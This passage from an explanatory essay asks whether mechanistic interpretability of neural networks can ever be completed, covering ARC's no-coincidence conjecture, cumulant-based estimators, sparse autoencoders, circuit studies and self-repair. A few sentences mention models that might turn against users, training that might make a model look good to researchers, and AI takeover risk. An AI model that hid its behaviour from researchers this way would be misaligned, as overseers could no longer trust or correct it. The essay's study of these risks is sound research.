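Naomi Saphra, another interpretability researcher, draws her comparison from evolutionary biology instead. Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the basic algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. On this view, researchers who examine only the finished network will miss the reasons for much of what they find, just as an anatomist without the theory of evolution could describe the human appendix but not explain why it is there.

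Sceptics also compare models with biological systems. *The limited upside of interpretability* treats evolved organisms and brains as plausibly the best reference class for large models, and the record of attempts to understand them is discouraging. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that methods for recording brain activity improved greatly over a decade, but neuroscience still lacks a theory of how that activity produces intelligent behaviour.

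These writers mostly agree about the facts of biology but disagree about what they imply for interpretability. Biology has been very useful and remains unfinished, so people with opposing views can find support in the comparison. It can help show whether interpretability can be completed, but only if the things that keep biology open are also true of neural networks.

### How a network differs from an organism

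Interpretability differs from biology in several ways that make it more likely to be completed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that understanding neural networks should be comparatively easy, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. "Designed" is only partly right, since nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces, but the rest of the argument is sound. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and if its input length is limited, the number of possible inputs is also finite, though astronomically large.

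Researchers also have full access to a network's numbers, which is another advantage. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can also repeat any experiment exactly. Chatbots vary their answers because a program picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, but researchers can turn this off or repeat the same random choices. The swap of Texas features for California features relied on exact repetition, because the researchers had to rerun the same prompt with only those features changed. As Nanda notes, neuroscientists cannot put a brain back into exactly the same state and run it again.

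Interpretability in effect starts where the Human Genome Project ended, because a network's parameters correspond to the genome sequence and are complete when training stops. But the hard questions in biology remained after the sequencing, and the simulated chip was just as finite, observable, repeatable and editable as a network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that nothing about how networks learn is hidden, and that the obstacle is the complexity of the process. Full access is still valuable in a more modest way, because any precisely stated question about what one network computes has a definite answer, and researchers can test each other's proposed answers on exactly the same network.

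The first difficulty in completing interpretability research is that the models keep changing. Biologists still study the same species of *C. elegans* as in 1986, whereas developers replace their language models every year or so. A complete explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer a closed question, but only about a model from 2024.

How much this matters depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different architectures and training data form similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models become larger and better. They also cite a 2026 finding that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and they consider the question open. Nanda expects deep principles to last, such as models' tendency to represent concepts as directions,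 but would not be surprised if models that reason at length before answering represent deception differently from older ones. If so, general knowledge about networks will accumulate, but researchers will have to redo much of the specific work for each new model.

A second difficulty is that a model's behaviour depends on its inputs, just as the genes that a minimal cell needs depend on its growth medium. Similarly, an engineer who understands the processor perfectly still cannot know what a new game will do without seeing its program. Prompts are not quite programs, but people keep writing new prompts, and a model that can search the web also receives pages that change from day to day. A claim that a model behaves in some way only under certain conditions is therefore closed only once someone specifies which inputs it covers.

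The meaning of a feature also depends on the outside world. Checking whether a feature represents Texas requires knowing about Texas, and the parameters alone do not provide that knowledge. Simon and colleagues observe that functions with this kind of meaning are very hard to express in mathematics. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by the pixels in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

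The third difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what would count as complete understanding. Biologists knew what a base was before they sequenced the genome, and what a neuron was before they mapped the worm's nervous system, but interpretability has no such unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes dividing a network into meaningful parts as a core open problem, and Lindsey and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

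The goal is equally unsettled. Jonas and Kording list several things that understanding a system might mean, including being able to repair it or to replace one of its parts with an artificial substitute. It could also mean explaining the system at each of the three levels that the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished: what problem the system solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. A technician can repair a system by swapping a broken part without knowing the algorithm.

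Anyone who would only be satisfied with a short explanation will probably be disappointed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that nobody is likely to reduce terabytes of parameters to a paragraph, because if that were possible, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. This is a good argument against expecting a short final answer, but not against standards like ARC's, which allow an explanation to be as long as the network itself.

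Research could remove only one of these difficulties, the lack of agreed units and goals. Simon and colleagues include a formal definition of "feature" among ten problems they expect theorists to solve within a decade. If they are right, "Which features does this model have?" will become a closed question. The other difficulties would remain, because developers could still train new models and people could still use them in new ways.

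### Physics and formal science

Simon and colleagues think that interpretability is the biology of neural networks, and that the networks also need a physics. They call it learning mechanics. Ordinary mechanics works out how an object moves from the forces acting on it, and learning mechanics would work out how a network's parameters move during training. In the simplest case each step of training follows the rule

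θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Every quantity in the rule is measurable. The difficulty is to predict where billions of such parameters will end up after a great many steps.

The proposed theory would mostly predict aggregates, as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. One partial success concerns the learning rate, η. With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate shrinks as the network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best value stays almost constant, and developers can now find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory behind this method describes the limit of infinite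 width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at realistic sizes.

A physics of this kind would pose some clear closed questions. For example, a model's loss falls along a power law as developers increase its size, data and computation, and researchers can measure the exponent, which determines how steep the curve is. No existing theory can reliably predict that exponent for realistic models. A theory that did would answer the question, and anyone could check its prediction against the measured value.

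But learning mechanics would not explain why Haiku says "Austin". Simon and colleagues do not want it to describe everything, and compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world. They expect researchers to need the biology as well, and a "psychology" that studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. The comparison with physics therefore makes completion more plausible mainly by requiring less detail. Advocates of learning mechanics also admit that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of training models, and that the systems it can explain are primitive next to a large language model. They reply that theories of single components, such as the learning rate, are already useful.

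Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider whether interpretability is closer to a formal science such as algebra. A network is a mathematical function, so every fact about what it computes follows from its parameters. But interpretability researchers rarely prove theorems. Like naturalists, they observe, form hypotheses and try to refute them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a "strange science" because it uses experiments to understand a mathematical object, rather than using mathematics to describe experimental results as physics does.

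Because neural networks are mathematical objects, many questions about them must have answers, but people may not be able to derive those answers. For example, no one has yet explained the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a target for the work, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's real activations over a stated range of inputs. Matching the final output is not enough. Once researchers choose the inputs and how close the match must be, whether an explanation is faithful becomes a closed question.

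An exact copy of the network would also pass this test, but the two philosophers further require an explanation to compress the network and help people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses its contents without making them any clearer. Requiring that people understand the result brings back the part of the problem that nobody has specified. The philosophers treat it as a conjecture that networks contain algorithms humans could understand.

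### Which questions can be closed

Interpretability as a whole is open-ended, because new models and uses will keep raising questions even if researchers settle on their basic concepts. But many questions within it are closed or could become closed.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| What does this network output for this input? | Closed; running the network gives the answer |
| Does changing this internal part change the output on these prompts? | Closed; researchers answer such questions routinely |
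| Can a mechanistic method match sampling on ARC's 432-parameter network? | Closed, with no known solution |
| Can a theory predict the exponent of a power law before anyone measures it? | Closed for a specified type of model and data, but unanswered for realistic ones |
| Which features does this model have? | Not closed until researchers agree on what a feature is |
| How do language models work? | Open-ended |

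Whether a particular explanation of a model is complete can also be a closed question, provided that people first choose a test for completeness. ARC's account of its ten-parameter network is arguably already complete. Choosing the test is a different kind of problem, because it depends on what people want the explanation for. An engineer who needs to repair a model may reasonably choose a different test from a scientist who wants to know why the model generalises.

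Some of the questions that matter most for safety are closed in only one direction. One example is "Will this model ever help someone build a weapon?" Once people agree on what counts as help, a single confirmed case is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires ruling out such help for every input the model could receive.

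## The argument that a complete explanation can be found

A question can be closed and still be out of reach, so agreeing on a test for a complete explanation does not show that anyone will ever pass it. The case for thinking that someone will pass it rests on three premises:

1. Every regularity in a computation has an explanation.
2. The explanation of a trained model is short and clear enough to use.
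3. Finding it costs little more than training the model did.

If all three are true, anyone with the resources to train a model also has the resources to explain it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC is making two big bets, that explanations exist and that finding them does not take too many resources. He thinks the first is "very likely to be true" but gives the second less than even odds. The premise about clarity matters most to researchers who want people to understand the explanation. ARC would accept one that only an algorithm can use.

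### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians are reluctant to attribute a striking pattern to chance. To twelve decimal places, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.999999999999, which looks like a whole number with a rounding error. Similar expressions built from π, e and square roots usually aren't close to a whole number, and the odds of one coming this close by chance are roughly one in a million million. Number theorists can explain why this one does. It is the sum of a series that starts with the whole number 640,320³ + 744, and all the later terms are extremely small.

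Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes a no-coincidence principle, which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians believe, without a proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. Any bias would need a reason, and almost every reason Gowers can imagine would have produced an obvious bias within the first million digits. No such bias appears in the trillions of digits calculated so far.

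The evidence for the principle is a long record of coincidences that mathematicians eventually explained. No one has proved it, and the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes it in *Opinion 90* as an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted.

The principle also needs a limit, because some coincidences are luck. Gowers once built a seven-digit number from digits in the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and found that it was prime. Only about 7% of numbers that size are prime, but the result needs no explanation beyond chance. Gowers excludes such cases by judging how natural a statement is, while Hilton hopes to use the statement's length instead. For example, 10 bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and only a large excess over ten needs an explanation.

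Christiano applies the principle to computation in general. Simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. He writes that people have eventually understood essentially every such result well enough to derive it. Language models are the exception so far. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but nobody can deduce the rate from its parameters. Training selected the model to solve these problems, which explains why a successful model exists, but not how it succeeds or on which inputs it would fail.

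Christiano thinks language models differ from the other cases only in how complicated they are. That is an extrapolation, since everything people have explained so far is much smaller than a language model.

### A version precise enough to be false

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns the idea into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that give every input a different output. Each circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

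With *n* = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, and that a computer can check it quickly. More exactly, there is an algorithm *V* that receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

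- for every *C* with the property, there is some π of polynomial length that makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none, and most complexity theorists think this is false. The 1% allowance makes the conjecture much weaker, because *V* can accept reasons that fall short of proof. For example, if a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the chance that it has the property by luck rises to about 37%. *V* therefore has to accept this structure as a reason, and will sometimes accept circuits that lack the property.

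Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure, which is evidence that interpretability is feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

Dunbar and Aaronson also move the conjecture closer to AI by replacing the circuits with wide neural networks that have random parameters. The replacement is suitable only if the network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent. They show that this requires each neuron to apply a nonlinear function that averages zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. ReLU fails because it is never negative, and in a deep ReLU network the outputs on different inputs become more and more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU fixes this by bringing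 its average to zero.

ARC says it might change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by luck. A good candidate for *V* would still be strong evidence that the conjecture is true.

### What undecidability rules out

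A common objection to the first premise comes from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints "Austin". If one could, we could take any program that prints nothing, add an instruction to print "Austin" when it finishes, and use the algorithm to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

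The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out an answer for any particular program. Unlike a general program, a neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If its input length is limited, someone could in principle run it on every possible input and answer any question about its outputs. An AI agent that can write unlimited notes to itself is more like a general program. Whether such an agent will ever do a given thing may be undecidable for the class as a whole, although whether it will do so within a million steps is decidable.

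The obstacle for finite systems is the amount of work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no known shortcut works in all cases. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) notes that even deciding whether two logic circuits always give the same output is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of other problems that appear to have none.

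ARC's property is at least as hard to decide. For any puzzle whose solutions a circuit can check, one can build a reversible circuit that flips its last *n* bits unless its first *n* bits solve the puzzle. An input ending in zeros produces an output ending in zeros only if the puzzle has a solution. So anyone who could always decide whether a circuit has ARC's property could also decide whether any such puzzle is unsolvable.

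This shows that no fast method is likely to find or check explanations for every possible circuit, which matters for the premise about the effort required. It does not show that a regularity can lack an explanation.

### Whether people could use the explanation

An explanation can be complete and very short but still useless. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random seed determine all its parameters, and they fit into a short program. But getting anything out of that program would require repeating the training. Winer suggests that a better explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and quicker to run than the last.

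Researchers who want people to understand a model assume that people are able to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system like a neural network, and in its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, as well as good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

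The principle would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. Some concepts that a model uses and people lack are only unfamiliar, and people could learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no argument for the principle. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that minds above some threshold might all be able to understand one another. But they limit the principle to systems within "some explanatory complexity class" and leave it to others to define the class. If the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. For now, the principle is better treated as a working assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a good argument against even its weak form should make researchers reconsider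 what they work on.

In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott class neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think explaining a model neuron by neuron is just as misguided. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons. They add that any shorter description has to leave something out, and that it tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

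Forecasters describe the weather using temperature, pressure and wind instead of tracking molecules, and physicists can explain why these quantities are enough. A complete explanation of a network could similarly describe the statistics of its activations without following each neuron. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. An account that is right on 99.9% of inputs may not help with a failure that happens once in a million, so a usable explanation has to be both compact and precise about rare events.

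*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the stronger claim that large models are plausibly computationally irreducible. A system is irreducible if the fastest way to predict its future state is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between, but ecologists often cannot predict an ecosystem this way. If a model acting in the world is like an ecosystem, studying its internals will not provide a faster way to predict what it will do.

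A reader of that essay replied that if we know roughly how AlphaZero works, we can predict that it will win, even though we cannot predict its moves without running it. Some of the most important questions about a model are similarly coarse, such as whether it would turn against its users. According to the essay, coarse predictions can be reliable but will probably be limited in scope. The ecologists it quotes also point out that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour afterwards, even when they could not have predicted it. ARC's version of the argument also holds if models are irreducible, because ARC only requires its estimates to be as efficient as running the model on samples.

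Another objection, made in the first reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is that models take in more of the world's detail than a person can hold. One response is to separate a model's mechanisms from its knowledge. An explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a state's capital doesn't have to explain why Texas chose Austin. Christiano lists this kind of separation among ARC's most ambitious goals. Winer adds that some facts about the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, can only be learned from data. He thinks sampling is a safe way to learn them because nothing has optimised the world to fool researchers, whereas training may have optimised a model to look good to them.

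This only partly answers the objection, because the stored facts still take up many parameters and the mechanisms for using them may vary between subjects. Another reader of Gao's essay, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the inputs but no single explanation that covers all of them. If so, a person could understand the model's behaviour in any region they chose to study, but not the whole model. That would fit the weak form of explanatory optimism better than the strong one.

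### Several explanations of one network

People who look for "the" explanation of a model assume that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if its two input bits differ. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" and accept either.

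The team searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for parts of the network that could reproduce its output on their own, then for logic gates whose values matched those parts' activations. Many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the other, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry out its intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing activations with those from other inputs, much as Lindsey's team replaced Texas with California, and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

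Larger models have a similar problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

XOR is a very easy task, and harder tasks may have fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea, which implies that networks that solve the same hard task should resemble one another. It proves that, under certain conditions, a linear formula converts the activations of one minimal network into those of another that solves the same task. That would help researchers apply findings from one model to another, but it wouldn't resolve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, which is that a single network can have many explanations. Large language models are also probably far from minimal.

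Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations of a model does little harm if people only want to predict or control it. ARC, for example, could use any explanation that gives accurate estimates. But having several is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which steps the model really takes, because the standard tests can approve incompatible answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation. Even if they are right, researchers would need stricter tests to recognise it.

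### The cost of finding an explanation

Christiano's riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He sees some support for this in the history of mathematics, where mathematicians found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and could usually explain them by hand as well. Gradient descent finds much more complicated patterns when it trains a network, and it might also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano still rates the bet "less than 50-50".

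Even that may be too generous, because mathematicians tend to notice patterns in things they already partly understand, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. The AlgZoo networks are also evidence against the bet, since nobody has fully explained one with 432 parameters, even though training it takes very little computation.

Christiano, one of the argument's leading advocates, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. ARC would have to automatically and efficiently explain trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Christiano is pursuing these goals because he thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

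Complexity theory gives another reason for doubt. Nobody can find the best circuit by trying every subset of a network's neurons, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem remain intractable with cleverer searches, even for simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Méloux and colleagues cite this work to explain why practical methods usually assess parts of a network one at a time.

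These worst-case results show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method works on every network, but the networks that people actually train may be easier. Theorists have known since the late 1980s that fitting even a three-neuron network to arbitrary data is intractable in the worst case, yet developers now successfully train networks with billions of parameters. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes a similar puzzle in mathematics, where theorems about the difficulty of finding proofs make the usual picture of how mathematicians work look unreasonable. Worst-case results therefore cannot settle Christiano's bet, which depends on whether anyone can find a method that works on ordinary networks.

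### An estimator that beats sampling

The best evidence that such a method might exist is ARC's estimator for random networks, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe in detail. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network that alternates between weighted sums and a function such as ReLU:

*M*(*x*) = *W*₍L₊₁₎ φ(*W*₍L₎ … φ(*W*₍₁₎*x*) … )

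Here *L* is the number of hidden layers, φ is the function, and each *W* is an *n* × *n* table of weights, where *n* is the network's width. The team chose all the weights at random and wanted to know each particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get the squared error down to ε², and each run takes about *n*² operations per layer. The new method follows the whole distribution of activations through the layers without running the network, using numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how activations vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

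The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
2. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. For example, averages *m* become *Wm*, and covariances Σ become *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. This step introduces no error of its own.
3. At each φ, replace the function with a series of polynomials that fits it well where the activations usually lie. Use the series to estimate the new cumulants, up to some maximum order *K*.
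4. At the last layer, read off the averages.

The idea is easy to check for a single neuron. If the neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, calculus shows that its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate of that average from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

Wide networks suit this method because each weighted sum adds up many small and almost unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and gets closer as the network gets wider. However, terms in which the same neuron appears more than once do not become small, because every neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. The algorithm has to treat these terms separately. Without this correction and a related one, making the network wider did not reduce the error. With both, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ.

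For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version takes about *n*/ε² operations, a factor of *n* fewer than the *n*²/ε² that sampling takes. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks whose activation function φ is a polynomial, and tested the method on ReLU networks. At a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

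The method's strength on rare events is relevant to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases. With about as much computation as *N* samples take, it outperformed every alternative the team tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in *N*. A compact statistical description can therefore still be informative about rare events, at least in a random network.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team did not optimise it for the hardware. No one knows how to match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks.

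### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the new result covers part of the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the parameters. If each update took little compute, explaining the finished model would take little more compute than training it, as the third premise requires.

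Nobody has worked out that step. In a random network, the estimator can ignore most higher-order cumulants because they are small. Training can make particular ones large and important, since the network relies on them to do its task. Tracking them all is impossible, because for a layer of 256 neurons the table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and the fourth-order table has more than four billion, and layers in large language models are much wider. The estimator would need information about which ones to track.

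In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the reason is that their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network is no longer random once it is partly trained.

One idea is to treat a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. The existing method could then handle the random part. But it may be impossible to identify the structured part by examining a finished network. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, which could rewrite any program so that nobody could, in a reasonable amount of time, learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone obfuscated a model's weights in this way,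 its behaviour would still have an explanation, but no one could extract it from the weights.

There is no particular reason to think ordinary training hides structure this thoroughly. But ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. This restricts the third premise considerably, because a complete explanation might be feasible only for a developer that collects the right information during training, and not for anyone who receives only the finished model.

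ARC also has no worked example of the plan. Winer writes that there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

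## How much of today's models has been explained

In 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then tried to predict each neuron's activations from its description, and the team scored how closely the predictions matched the actual activations, with 1 being a perfect match. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, were explained well, with scores of 0.8 or more.

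The percentage of a model that researchers have explained depends on what they count. For example, ARC can describe 31% of the neurons in its 432-parameter network but still cannot estimate the network's accuracy from those descriptions.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The simplest measure of a sparse autoencoder is the share of the variation in a model's activations that it reproduces. If *h* is a real activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt copy and *h̄* the average activation, then

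variance explained = 1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance at that one layer. The unexplained remainder might be unimportant noise, or it might contain much of what is necessary for the model to work.

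Researchers can test an autoencoder's copies of a layer's activations by putting them into the model in place of the real ones and measuring how much the loss rises. They often report the result as "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss with that layer's activations set to zero and 100% is the model's normal loss. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.5 with the copies, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss, which sounds nearly complete.

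An autoencoder's reconstruction looks much less impressive when the loss it adds is converted into training compute, because the last small improvements in loss take the most compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao basically agreed and said that the usual scale gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda also agreed, but warned that the conversion is hard to do accurately. When Gao and colleagues tested an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, the result matched a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. All these figures are for a single layer, and studying circuits requires replacing several.

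Autoencoders miss some features altogether. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton's team found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. That autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but about 65% never became active, leaving roughly 12 million in use. The team expected to need about a billion working features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Nobody knows how many features a model has in total, so the share that researchers have found is also unknown.

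It is unclear whether there is a fixed list of features to find. Barez and colleagues list several ways autoencoders fail, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured this change in 2025 on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the features were the same from one run to the next.

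Interpretable-looking features can also appear in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A count of interpretable features is therefore hard to assess unless researchers report the same count for an untrained network.

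### What attribution graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs, the kind of diagram they drew for the Dallas example, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose prompts that interested them, many of them short and meant to test a particular idea, so the figure doesn't describe what people ask Claude in general. Even a successful graph captures only part of the computation on its prompt.

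One reason is that the substitute network is a poor copy when it runs alone. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found that their best substitute chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. To study a prompt, they therefore add a correction at each step to make up the difference. The graph then matches the model exactly on that prompt, but nobody has explained the corrections.

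The 2025 graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that information about Texas moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. For some prompts, that reason is the main thing a researcher wants to know.

### The circuit that finds the right name

Another approach is to explain one behaviour as fully as possible. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers:

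1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. A last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, the team replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages. The full model favoured the right name over the wrong one by 3.56 units, and the circuit did so by 3.10, or 87% as much. This result covers only one preference, on sentences of one pattern. The circuit is also not small, with 26 of the model's 144 heads. The team left all the layers of neurons running normally during the test and did not explain them.

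When the team disabled the three heads that did most of the copying, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contributed little took over the copying. This self-repair is a serious obstacle because researchers can disable an important part, see almost no change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

If a part directly adds *d* to the score of the right answer, and disabling it lowers the final score by only Δ, the self-repair is *d* − Δ. For example, if disabling a head that adds 2 units lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5.

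Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied the causes of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found that it also happens on ordinary text, is usually incomplete and varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Part of it comes from a step that rescales a model's activations to a standard size before the output. When researchers remove one contribution, this step enlarges the others, which can restore up to 30% of what was lost. In other cases, some neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output stop doing so when the head is disabled.

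Because of self-repair, researchers cannot work out what share of a model's behaviour its parts account for by disabling them one at a time and adding up the effects. They also have to disable parts in combination.

### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid tangled circuits by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

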